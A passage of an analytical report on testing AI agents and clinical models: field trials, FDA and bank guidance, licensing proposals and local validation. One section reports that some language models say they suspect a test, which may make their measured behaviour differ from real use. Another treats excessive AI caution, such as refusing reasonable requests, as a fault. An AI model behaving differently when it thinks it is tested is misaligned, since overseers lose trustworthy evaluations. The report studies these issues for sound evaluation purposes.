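Workplace studies can be much larger. In August 2024, Alibaba randomised 647 customer service workers on its shopping platform Taobao into two groups. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses their 680,676 chats. One group supervised an agent that Alibaba had developed that May. The agent handled standard problems, which made up about 6% of chats, and the workers took over when it had difficulty. The other group handled all their chats themselves.

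On the standard problems, chats were 16.8% shorter with the agent, and customers were no more likely to come back within a week about the same issue. The agent would therefore have scored about as well as the workers on a benchmark that measures whether the problem was solved. But customers' ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale.

Wang and colleagues compared the agent's chats with similar ones that workers had handled alone.

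| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Change in length | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | −0.86 |
| Software detected a problem the agent couldn't solve | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change |
| A worker chose to step in | 12.3% | +9.5% | −0.52 |
| Software detected a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | −0.93 |

Multiplying each change in rating by its share of chats suggests that about two-thirds of the overall fall in ratings came from chats that the agent finished alone. Customers seem to have disliked how it communicated even when it solved their problem. But only 17% of all chats in the study received a rating, and customers who rate chats may differ from those who don't.

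Human supervision worked best when it came early. Once customers were frustrated, workers sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions, and these customers were 6 percentage points more likely to come back with the same problem. A hospital that relies on physicians to catch an agent's mistakes should check how much effort they put into catching them.

The agent also affected chats it didn't handle. Workers who supervised it had more time for the remaining 94% of chats, and their ratings on those chats rose by 0.09 points. Testing the agent by itself could not have revealed this. A system's effect can also depend on who uses it. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports another experiment at Alibaba, in which the best service workers became faster but gave poorer service with an AI assistant.

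### Accurate models that did not improve care

The same problem arises with predictive models. The AUC depends only on the scores and the outcomes, so it doesn't measure whether anyone acts on a score. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with an AI model's help than without it, although the model alone outperformed both groups. At Michigan, most of the sepsis patients flagged by Epic's model had already received timely antibiotics.

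With a predictive model, though, the loss occurs almost entirely after the model has produced its score, while users of a conversational system can also leave out information before the model responds. When an agent with good test results fails to help, a hospital can look for the problem at either stage. The Oxford trial shows how to tell the two apart by checking whether the right answer appeared in the conversation.

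### Models that suspect a test

People who validated sepsis models never had to consider whether a model would behave differently because it was being tested. During tests, some language models released in 2026 generate text saying that the situation may be a test. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

If a test run contains signs that it is a test, the measured success rate may partly reflect the agent's response to those signs. More test cases of the same kind would make the figure more precise but wouldn't remove this error. An agent whose output mentions a suspected test doesn't necessarily act differently, and if it does, the change could raise or lower its success rate. It might also mistake real use for a test. Evidence from live use doesn't depend on the assumption that an agent behaves the same way in tests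 and in use, so it is more valuable for agents than it was for predictive models.

### How long a field result lasts

A good field trial can estimate what one configuration achieved with particular staff, training and patients, and give some idea of how much the effect varies between sites. Agweyu and colleagues estimated the effect separately for 16 clinics and found little variation. If their central estimates are right, the odds ratio in another Penda clinic would probably lie between about 0.5 and 1.2. This is the kind of forecast statisticians make for predictive models, but it applies to clinics with the same owner, record system and quality checks.

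By the time such results appear, the model is usually out of date.

| Study | Model | Data collected | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Alibaba's agent from May 2024 | August 2024 | May 2026 |
| Bean and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | August to October 2024 | February 2026 |
| Korom and colleagues | GPT-4o | January to April 2025 | July 2025 |
| Agweyu and colleagues | GPT-4o, May 2025 release | April to July 2025 | June 2026 |
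| Brodeur and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Flash | April to November 2025 | March 2026 |
| Breda and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash | June 2025 to April 2026 | May 2026 |

OpenAI reports that o3 scored twice as high as GPT-4o on HealthBench, and it had already released o3 when Korom's study appeared. Agweyu and colleagues call their own result a "temporal benchmark" rather than a fixed estimate of what such tools can do.

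Larger trials would make this worse. The Penda trial's best estimate was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, or a fall from about 2.0% to 1.5%. The usual formula for the number of patients needed in each group is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two failure rates. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. With these rates, $n$ is about 10,800. Using the trial's own allowances for patients who share a clinician and for those who drop out, the total comes to about 36,000 patients. At the pace of the Penda trial, enrolling them would take about ten months. If a pinned model version lasts 16 months and the trial starts four months after its release, the hospital would have about two months left in which to use the result.

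Companies often change the configuration much faster than that. Meta retests one of its data analysis agents as it evolves, and She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, had records of 574 benchmark runs for that agent alone. The task list has to change too. *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark of 94 tasks taken from companies' real requirements, notes that researchers usually build a benchmark once, while business needs keep changing.

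Findings about people will probably remain valid longer than findings about models. Patients will still leave out symptoms when they talk to newer models, and busy clinicians will still skip warnings. Better models may compensate for some of this by asking better questions, as the Fitbit study suggests. Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether gains on medical benchmarks will carry over to real users, and finding out will require testing the new models with users.

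Organizations can keep field evidence current by collecting a little of it at every update. *CARE* (2026) describes a customer service agent whose new versions must first pass offline tests. Each new version then serves part of the live traffic while the old one serves the rest, and the company compares customer satisfaction between the two. A hospital could do the same with events that occur many times a day, such as physicians changing a draft order before signing it. It could not detect a small rise in missed infections this way, because each version would be replaced before enough patients had passed through the ward.

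## Official documents and licensing proposals

US regulators have not yet worked out how to test AI agents. Bank regulators have left agents out of their guidance on models, and the medical device regulator has published a list of questions. Several groups of physicians and policy researchers have proposed licensing AI systems much as states license doctors. These texts indicate what institutions expect to carry over from predictive models, but they contain no data on whether the tests they describe work.

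### Bank guidance on model risk

On April 17, 2026, the three federal agencies that supervise US banks replaced the 2011 guidance on models. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), sets out the scope of the new guidance. Validation remains central to the guidance, which covers checking that a model's design is sound, comparing its outputs with what happened, and monitoring it in use, including for models bought from vendors.

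The agencies define a model as a method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". Most of what an agent produces doesn't fit that definition, unlike a credit score. The agencies also explicitly excluded generative and agentic AI because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving".

That reason concerns the age of the technology and how fast it changes, so it is weak evidence that validation can't work for agents. The exclusion also depends on the technology, not the task. Suppose a bank has a language model read loan applications and estimate each applicant's chance of default. The bank eventually learns who defaulted, so it could calculate an AUC as it would for an older credit model. The guidance would still exclude the language model. If an agent handled the applications and consulted a conventional credit model, the guidance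 would cover the credit model but not the agent, even though the agent might send the credit model the wrong applicant's data.

The guidance excludes agents, but a footnote quoted in Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, a vendor's blog post, tells banks to use their own risk management and governance practices to decide on controls for systems that the guidance doesn't cover. The exclusion also matters less because the guidance is not enforceable even for credit models. According to KPMG, supervisors will criticise a bank only when insufficient risk management is linked to unsafe or unsound practices or to violations of law. Nothing in the exclusion suggests that a bank could escape such criticism because an agent caused the problem.

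The agencies also promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including agents. In a later report, the OCC still described the request as planned, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*, and listed validation among the challenges of advanced AI. It is unclear whether the agencies have since issued the request.

### The FDA's discussion paper

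The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. In a summary written for an advisory committee in 2024, the FDA said its approach to generative AI devices shared many similarities with its approach to AI devices in general. In August 2026, it used a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions to ask the public how far it could extend that approach.

On its page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy. The FDA also leaves open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper discusses. Policy may take a long time to follow. The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and key guidance came years later, according to the law firm Covington's alert *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper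 on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that the FDA is considering new methods because the usual ones suit devices with bounded inputs and fixed outputs. A sepsis model, for example, takes the same list of entries for every patient and returns one score. The FDA thinks that sampling inputs and outputs may be impractical for a device that accepts any question and may answer it differently each time.

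The margin of error of a random sample depends on how many cases it contains and hardly at all on how many could have occurred, so the difficulty of sampling does not come from the number of possible questions. Michigan's 38,455 hospital stays covered a tiny fraction of the combinations of entries a patient's record could contain, but they still gave a good estimate of the sepsis model's AUC because they were the stays that had occurred.

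Sampling is hard because there are no real questions to draw from before launch, and because a sample of a few hundred questions will probably miss the rare ones that lead to dangerous answers. To be 95% confident that an agent makes a dangerous error in fewer than one in 10,000 runs, testers would have to grade about 30,000 runs and find no such error, since $0.9999^{30{,}000}\approx0.05$.

### What the manufacturer would test

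*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (Innolitics, 2026) gives the fullest account of the FDA's paper. Innolitics helps companies get devices through FDA review, so its description of the paper is more useful than its favorable opinion of it. According to Innolitics, the FDA wants manufacturers to test the finished product, configured as users will receive it. Testing only the foundation model, the general-purpose model inside the product, would not be enough. In the notation used for $R$, the manufacturer would test $m$ and $c$ together.

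That is consistent with the experiments on agent software, but it leaves open whose configuration counts. If each hospital connects its own records and adds its own instructions, no hospital runs exactly the device the manufacturer tested. In the liver MRI study, even an unchanged prompt scored lower at a second hospital.

The FDA would ask for more evidence for riskier software, and would judge risk on two scales, what the software does and how much harm would follow if someone relied on a wrong output. On the first scale, software may give information, direct someone towards an action, act under a clinician's supervision, or act alone. Advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy ranks low. Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high although it is only information, and adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't lower its rank.

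The ward agent would rank fairly high because a missed infection can kill, but its exact place is debatable, since a draft order could count as either a supervised action or a strong recommendation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) criticizes this kind of ambiguity and asks for objective criteria with worked examples. It also warns that if requirements jump between two categories, manufacturers will design products to fall into the cheaper one. Covington notes that the FDA paper doesn't specify how much evidence each combination of activity and harm would require.

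### Benchmarks modelled on medical training

The paper calls its approach to testing "competency-based". According to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026), the FDA drew high-level inspiration from how medicine evaluates and credentials clinicians. A device would first go through benchmarking, a large number of tests outside clinical care. Innolitics lists ten elements in four groups. The examples in the last column apply these elements to the ward agent.

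| Group | What the benchmarks would cover | A possible test of the ward agent |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies, staying within scope, expressing uncertainty | The patient's blood pressure falls between one question and the next |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge, gathering information, calculation, communication | A patient with failing kidneys needs an antibiotic dose |
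| Generalizability | Repeated runs, rewordings and long conversations; different groups of people | Nurses with different dialects ask the same question |
| Agentic conduct | Planning within limits, recognising tool errors, stopping for approval before irreversible actions | A tool returns the wrong patient's vital signs |

An agent could also fail by being too cautious, because refusing reasonable requests or sending every patient to the emergency department would count against it. The manufacturer would have to set passing scores in advance and use graders, including any language-model judges, that are independent of both itself and the model's developer.

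"Generalizability" has a narrower meaning here than it does in statistics. The two elements Innolitics lists involve rewording questions and comparing groups of people, but not testing the device at another hospital. An agent could give the same answer to five wordings of a question about blood cultures and still fail at a hospital where the laboratory files cultures under another name.

Innolitics also says the FDA is open to benchmarks that every manufacturer would use. These would make devices easier to compare than tests that each company writes itself. But according to the paper, public benchmarks can leak into a model's training data, become so easy that they no longer separate good models from better ones, or fail to represent real patients. All of these problems are likely to worsen the longer a shared benchmark stays in use.

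### Clinical confirmation

The FDA accepts that benchmarks may not establish how a device will perform in clinical use. It therefore describes five ways to confirm benchmark results, listed in increasing order of rigour and of patients' exposure to the device.

| Approach | How it could work for the ward agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The agent runs on past patients' records | Nobody responds to its answers |
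| Shadow deployment | The agent runs on current patients, and staff don't see its outputs | Nobody responds, and nurses have little reason to ask it anything |
| Standardized interactions | Trained actors play patients, or nurses play themselves | People behave differently when nothing is at stake |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge the agent's work on real cases | Clinicians disagree |
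| Prospective study | Staff use the agent, and researchers follow the patients | The vendor may retire the model before the results appear |

Retrospective evaluation is ordinary external validation if the records come from a hospital that played no part in development. Shadow deployment carries over less easily. It works well for a sepsis score, which a computer can calculate from the record without anyone noticing, and it worked at Penda Health's clinics, where AI Consult read the control group's notes and displayed nothing. But the ward agent answers questions, and few nurses would keep asking them if they never got a reply. The hospital could instead run the agent on questions that nurses put to colleagues, although these may differ from the questions they would ask the agent. The Chamber of Commerce asks the FDA for examples of when shadow deployment would give reliable enough evidence,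 which seems a sensible request.

Not every device would need a prospective study. Where a question has no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of clinicians or with a "median clinician in practice". It has not decided how many cases such a comparison would need, and asks for advice.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation "essentially describe verification and validation", the two steps that device makers already follow. Verification checks whether a product meets its written specification, and validation checks whether it meets its users' needs. If Lenz is right, the FDA could drop the comparison with doctors and still require the same tests.

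Lenz also raises a harder problem. Manufacturers normally derive passing scores from a device's specification, but the paper doesn't discuss how to write one for a device whose outputs vary. Lenz thinks this question should come before any discussion of tests. Relins and Birks raised the same problem about open-ended prose, and using the word "competency" doesn't solve it.

### More uncertainty before sale, more monitoring after it

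The paper's most consequential question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before it goes on sale, in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The manufacturer might periodically rerun the benchmarks, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for falling performance.

There is a good case for relying less on studies before launch and more on monitoring afterwards. A study before launch measures one version of a device, and the vendor may soon replace the model inside it. Monitoring also uses the questions people actually ask, which no one can sample in advance. Innolitics has argued for this approach since 2024, partly because studies before launch are expensive and can bankrupt a company before it sells anything.

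How much the trade harms patients depends on how much of the agent's work people review. Suppose clinicians review a random 2% of runs and always recognise a harmful error. On average, 50 harmful errors will have happened by the time they see the first one, because each has a one in 50 chance of being reviewed. This average is the same whether harmful errors are common or rare. Reviewing 20% of runs lowers it to five. Complaints from staff would reveal some errors sooner, and a physician who reads each draft order would stop others from reaching the patient. Earlier access to a useful agent might justify 50 clumsy letters to families, but it would not justify 50 tenfold overdoses.

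The FDA may not adopt the trade. Lenz notes that its guidance already lets post-launch data fill gaps in the evidence for new devices, but that its device centre has been reluctant to rely on this in practice.

Monitoring also has to account for vendor updates. The FDA asks how device makers could detect and respond to changes in a foundation model that another company controls. It suggests a voluntary file in which a developer would describe its model to the FDA in confidence and could commit to giving notice of updates. Device makers could refer to the file, with permission, but would still have to test their own devices. The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". A contract that requires notice seems more dependable, at least for a customer large enough to get one.

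The FDA proposes no separate framework for agents. Covington reports that the agency considers some agents outside its remit and asks whether the others need additional evaluation and oversight. The FDA has gone further than the bank regulators by describing tests that an agent might have to pass, but it doesn't require any of them.

### Responses by the October deadline

The public had until October 19, 2026 to comment on the paper. RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from a professional society for people who work in regulation, reports more than 500 comments, with widely varying advice. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) lists patients, healthcare providers and device companies among the commenters. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the paper would inform future guidance.

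In its response, the Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and foundation model developers, supports rigorous evaluation but objects to broad claims of "competency". It wants manufacturers to name the tasks a device should perform safely, such as gathering information or recognising when a patient needs urgent care, and to report where the device is and isn't reliable.

The Chamber's members have an interest in tests that are narrow and predictable. Even so, the Chamber's task list is close to Sperrin and colleagues' conclusion that a predictive model is only ever "valid for" a stated population and setting. But nurses won't keep to the list, so a manufacturer that validates an agent for six tasks also has to show what happens when a nurse asks for a seventh.

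### The argument for licensing

Some physicians and policy researchers think that a competent AI system should get something like a doctor's licence. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra, 2025) starts from the limits of device regulation. The FDA had cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow tasks, but a generative model can do many. One company may build the model, another fine-tune it and a third extend it, so nobody is clearly accountable for the result.

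Craven (2026), in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*, describes a similar proposal by Bakul Patel, a senior director at Google, and David Blumenthal of the Harvard School of Public Health. Google develops medical AI systems such as AMIE and would benefit from a workable route to approval. Together, the proposals make roughly this argument:

1. A generative model can take part in so many different interactions that nobody could evaluate them all before it goes on sale.
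2. Clinicians also meet far more kinds of case than any examination could include.
3. Society lets them practise anyway, because it combines examinations with supervised training, limits on what each clinician may do, and oversight throughout their careers.
4. Regulators could therefore let an AI system practise if it met comparable standards.

Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (2026), in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, apply the argument to agents that make care decisions without a clinician reviewing each case, and connect it to the shortage of physicians. In an interview published by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Bergman says that tools that make physicians faster can add only limited capacity because they still depend on the number of physicians, and that systems that work alone could add more.

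Bergman describes how this might work at a rural clinic that has lost its physicians. The AI system would first have to score at or above the human median on all three steps of the US medical licensing examination and on any relevant specialty exams. It would then see a set number of patients at the clinic while human clinicians reviewed the cases. If it did well, it would get a one- or two-year licence for a limited scope of practice in that setting. For instance, it might be allowed to take histories and recommend next steps, but not to prescribe without a clinician.

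Bressman and colleagues would move more of the supervised work to accredited centres, in what they call a residency. A summary by Penn LDI lists the later stages. Each health system would decide what a licensed AI may do on its premises and could withdraw permission. The developer would rerun updated benchmarks every year. A board could put a system on probation, require changes or revoke its licence, and would keep a public record of these actions.

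### What an examination shows about a model

The first two steps of the argument are true, but they don't set generative models apart, because nobody tested the sepsis model on every possible patient either. The argument therefore depends on the third step. Examining a person on a few hundred questions works because human abilities tend to go together and to last. Someone who can explain how to treat sepsis can almost certainly read a temperature chart, and will still be able to next month, so examiners never have to check.

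A small calculation shows how much depends on this. Let $x$ be a candidate's exam score and $y$ the quality of the candidate's work on the ward, both measured in standard deviations from the average. If the correlation between them is $\rho$ and both follow a bell curve, the expected quality of the work is

$$\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]=\rho x$$

and actual quality varies around that value with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. Take a candidate who scores one standard deviation above average. If $\rho$ is 0.7, the chance that this candidate does below-average work is about 16%. If $\rho$ is 0.2, it is about 42%, and the exam has told the hospital very little.

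These correlations are invented, but they illustrate a real problem. A correlation measured among medical graduates may not hold for AI systems. To measure it for AI systems, researchers would have to test many of them both on the exam and at work.

The evidence so far suggests caution. In AIPatient Arena, the model with the highest overall score usually failed to cover the patient's past medical history, which would be very unusual for a medical graduate with top marks. In the Oxford trial, a model's exam scores did not predict how well people did with its help.

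Advocates of licensing disagree about the value of exams. Bergman and colleagues would make passing one the first requirement. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, writes that a board-style exam is "no longer a meaningful benchmark", because models can excel at it and still invent facts, flatter users or behave unpredictably in practice. Bressman seems right. An exam for AI would have to test for the failures that models are prone to, some of which examiners of doctors have had little reason to look for.

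Testers can also examine a model more extensively than the analogy suggests. Medical exams are short because candidates get tired and examiners' time is expensive. A model can attempt 30,000 cases and then attempt them again with the names changed. The limit is how many answers people can grade reliably. Where a program can check the answers instead, there is no reason to keep the exam as short as one for humans.

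A doctor remains the same person after passing an exam, but a vendor that controls a hosted model can replace it at any time, so the examined ability may not last. If endpoints run by outside hosts change at random, at the rate the log-probability study suspected, about two-thirds of them would change at least once before an annual re-examination. A licence would need to name a fixed version and lapse when the vendor changes it.

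Copies of a model also share their mistakes, unlike human colleagues. Suppose each of 100 physicians has an independent 5% chance of holding a dangerous misconception about a drug. About five will hold it, and the other 95 physicians' patients are safe from it. If one model with the same 5% chance works at 100 hospitals, there is a 95% chance that no hospital is affected and a 5% chance that all of them are. The expected number affected is still five, but no nearby colleague would catch the mistake. Revoking the model's licence would also remove it from all 100 hospitals at once, which would be hard on a rural clinic with no one else to provide care.

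These objections apply less to supervised practice than to the exam, because supervised practice measures the work itself. A residency for the ward agent would be a field study of one configuration at one accredited centre. Whether its results apply to a hospital elsewhere is the familiar question of external validation. A young doctor who moves to a new hospital learns its protocol and asks where things are, but somebody has to reconfigure an agent, and that can introduce new faults. The licensing advocates appear to recognise this. Bressman and colleagues would have each health system vet its own installation, and Bergman calls local validation "nonnegotiable", citing the Epic Sepsis Model.

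*Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence* (Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye, 2025), an editorial in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, calls the first of the proposals, published in the same journal, a "clever thought experiment". The editors welcome the proposal's flexibility but list several unresolved problems. Someone would still have to assess a model's potential for harm before its use, so some central regulation would probably remain. Nobody has settled who would be liable for errors. Medical boards know how to license clinicians, but it is uncertain whether anyone could build boards with the same expertise in AI. The editors also think existing rules are adequate for many single-purpose tools, which suggests a hospital could avoid much of the difficulty by buying narrower tools.

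The supervision may be hard to staff. Chevon Rariy, a member of the FDA's advisory committee on digital health, told Craven that the licensing idea reflects an important shift in thinking, but that exhausted clinicians cannot realistically audit every AI output. Rariy also wants validation in community clinics and patients' homes as well as in academic hospitals, where an accredited centre would most likely be.

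### Utah's trial of prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah became the first US state to let an AI system renew prescriptions without a doctor. The system, made by Doctronic, covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Physicians review its output for the first 250 patients, and it refers complex cases to clinicians. TechTarget reports that it can renew only existing prescriptions from a licensed clinician, for up to 90 days at a time.

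Doctronic has a waiver, not a licence. State and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it had no plans to intervene, according to *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026). Utah and the company regard prescribing as the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Bressman argues that the system meets the FDA's own definition of a device. The dispute affects what evidence a developer must produce, because a device maker has to satisfy the FDA before sale, while Doctronic had to satisfy only the state.

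In a set of slides on the early results, the State of Utah reported that clinicians reviewing the cases agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. Most disagreements carried only mild risk, and the system tended to be too cautious. The state also removed one drug from the list and began an independent evaluation.

The independent evaluation matters because the first five months of data came from reviews by Doctronic's own physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Under the FDA's discussion paper, the graders would be independent of the manufacturer. Agreement is also easy to achieve on this task, because most requests to renew a long-standing prescription are probably appropriate and a program that approved all of them would agree with physicians most of the time. The state's slides describe excessive caution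 as good, but the FDA would count it as a fault if it went far enough. A patient who has to wait for an appointment to renew a blood pressure drug may miss doses.

Reviewing 250 patients can reveal common errors but not rare ones. Even if the physicians had found no serious errors, the true rate could be as high as 1.2% (with 95% confidence), or 120 serious errors among 10,000 patients. The review would also provide little evidence about any drug that few of the 250 were taking.

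Physicians objected from the start, and Fortune (2026) quoted the view that doctors "must remain responsible for clinical decisions". In April, the state's Medical Licensing Board sent a letter about the trial to the office in charge of it (ACDIS, *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*). By July, the board wanted the trial halted (Constantin, 2026, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*). Bressman, who supports licensing, calls Utah's approach a flawed playbook, in which companies choose their own benchmarks, persuade regulators that these are adequate, and study performance after launch.

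Michelle Mello, a professor of health law, takes a milder view in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. She considers most of the drugs low risk but warns that approving one use of AI tends to lead quickly to others. Utah had already approved a second company.

Renewing prescriptions is also a much narrower job than the ward agent's. The system either renews a drug or passes the request to a clinician, so independent physicians could label a few thousand past requests and anyone could score the system against their labels. Before copying the trial, another state could test the unchanged system on its own residents' past requests.

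## Local practice: repeated testing at the place of use

*External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) advises hospitals to test each clinical model on their own patients before using it, and to keep retesting it for as long as they use it. A state that tested a prescription system on its own residents' past requests would be following the same advice.

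### The case for testing locally

Youssef and colleagues object mainly to what people conclude from external validation. Researchers rarely study whether a model helps patients, so external validation is often the last test before use. People then assume a model is safe everywhere because it passed on one or two conveniently available datasets. Many models also use inputs that depend on how a hospital delivers care, so Youssef and colleagues would question how a model that predicts readmissions could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

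They propose starting with the hospital's historical records. Next comes shadow deployment, which they call "silent mode", in which the hospital compares the model's hidden scores with what happened to the patients. This can reveal faults that don't show up in old records. For example, a lab result stamped 9:00 in the archive may not have reached the live record until 11:00. The hospital then fine-tunes the model on the data from the silent phase, puts it into use, and keeps monitoring and updating it.

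Fine-tuning produces a different model, which can't be fairly tested on the patients whose data were used to tune it. The hospital needs to keep some patients out of the fine-tuning data or run a second silent phase.

Epic's second sepsis model also takes this local approach. It trains on each hospital's own data, whereas version 1 used the same coefficients at every hospital, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. An Epic spokesperson quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* said development began in February 2021, four months before the critical Michigan study appeared. On that timeline, the study may have influenced the redesign, which Youssef and colleagues attribute to criticism, but can't have started it.

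By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations still used version 1. Version 2 did better than version 1 at all four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied. Nobody can tell how much of the gain came from local tuning, because Epic had also changed the type of model and the definition of sepsis, and all four systems had tuned the model before the study began.

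Some local problems remain after tuning. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available, when the model can't yet give a reliable score. The hospital could reduce that share by testing blood sooner, but retraining the model wouldn't help.

### Small hospitals, rare harms and buying decisions

A hospital with 1,000 adult stays a year and a sepsis rate of 3% has 30 cases a year to test a model on. If the model catches 18 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 42% to 75%. The hospital may also have nobody to do the analysis. According to Fierce Healthcare, an editorial published with the 2021 Michigan study argued that health systems must support data scientists who can evaluate such models. That is much easier for a university hospital than for a rural one.

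Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) would want a pilot even if a similar hospital already had results. In *All models are local*, a longer version of their argument, they say that nobody has a validated measure of similarity between populations. Two hospitals with similar patients may also have different equipment and procedures.

A small hospital doesn't have to choose between the two kinds of evidence, because it can combine them. Suppose an agent's success rate averages $\mu$ at other hospitals and varies between them with standard deviation $\tau$. If the hospital's own estimate is $\hat p$, with standard error $s$, a sensible combined estimate is

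$$w\hat p+(1-w)\mu,\qquad w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}$$

If the agent succeeds in 70 of 100 local runs, $s$ is 4.6 percentage points. With an average of 80% elsewhere and a $\tau$ of 5 points, the combined estimate is about 75%. If hospitals differ more, with a $\tau$ of 15 points, the combined estimate is 71%, because results from elsewhere get less weight.

Local samples will also usually miss rare harms. If an agent makes a dangerous error in one of every 5,000 runs, a hospital that reviews 300 runs has a 6% chance of seeing one. A hundred hospitals doing the same would see about six in total, but someone would have to combine their results to know that. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* notes that no formal system monitored Epic's sepsis tool across sites, and that nobody had to report cases of poor care caused by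 faulty AI to a central body.

Hospitals also need outside evidence to decide what to buy, since they can't run every product on the market in silent mode. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reported that version 1 of Epic's model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. A cancer centre could have considered that finding before signing a contract. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* found that Epic's models generally performed worse, and more variably, than the company had reported, so buyers had reason to discount the company's figures.

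A hospital can use external validation to choose a product, and local validation to decide whether to start using it and whether to keep using it. *All models are local* therefore goes too far in suggesting that external validation may not be necessary.

### What changes for an agent

A hospital can test a sepsis model without showing clinicians its predictions, then check those predictions against which patients develop sepsis. Someone has to grade an agent's advice, because there is no comparable outcome to check it against. The hospital also usually can't retrain the vendor's language model, so it has to correct errors by changing the agent's prompts, tools and permissions.

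Stanford Medicine's experience suggests that local testing also depends a lot on whether the task is fixed. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, which lets staff use language models with a patient's whole record. Its corresponding author, Nigam Shah, also helped write the 2023 proposal for recurring local validation.

ChatEHR runs some fixed prompts automatically, for example to look for surgical site infections. Clinicians label a set of test cases for each automation, and the team reruns the set whenever a vendor updates or retires the model. This is close to what Youssef and colleagues proposed.

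Staff can also ask ChatEHR anything in a chat window. The team found that benchmarks were not enough to monitor this use, because no set of tests can cover every request. The team sorts the logs into common tasks, estimates error rates for the most common one, and asks users to report errors.

### A procedure for the ward agent

The ward agent answers open questions and also drafts orders under a written protocol, so it needs both kinds of testing. A hospital could proceed as follows:

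1. Fix the configuration and the permitted tasks. Store the model version, prompts, tools and permissions. List what the agent may do, such as report lab results, quote the sepsis protocol and draft orders for blood cultures. Decide how it should respond to anything else.
2. Sample real requests. Before launch, collect questions that nurses ask colleagues, including on night shifts. Keep some of them away from whoever edits the prompts.
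3. Grade the runs. Let a program check lab facts and draft orders, and have physicians grade the advice. Define a serious failure before anyone sees the results, for instance an order for the wrong patient or a missed order for cultures.
4. Operate in shadow. Start the agent automatically whenever a patient develops a fever, so that the test doesn't depend on nurses' questions. Compare its hidden draft with what physicians order over the next few hours, and have someone review the differences, since the physicians may be wrong.
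5. Release the agent on one ward, with a physician approving every order. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends limited rollouts with stopping criteria set in advance. One order for the wrong patient might be enough to stop.
6. Widen permissions one at a time. Good results on lactate tests might justify letting the agent order those without a signature, but they provide little evidence about antibiotics.
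7. Monitor a random sample of runs, and investigate every complaint. Log the model version with each run so that staff can trace errors to a particular change.
8. Retest when something changes.

Physicians' reactions to the drafts are useful in steps 5 to 7 but hard to interpret. If physicians sign 99% of drafts unchanged, the drafts may be excellent or the physicians may not be reading them. Korom and colleagues had a similar difficulty at Penda Health's clinics, where clinicians who left a red warning unresolved might have missed it, not read it or disagreed with it.

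Random samples and complaints also serve different purposes. *MATRI* (2026) filters and reviews a maternal health assistant's conversations every week to find recurring failures. It rightly doesn't use the results to estimate an overall safety rate, since the filtered conversations don't represent ordinary use.

The last step needs rules about how much to retest.

| What changed | Example | What to retest |
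|---|---|---|
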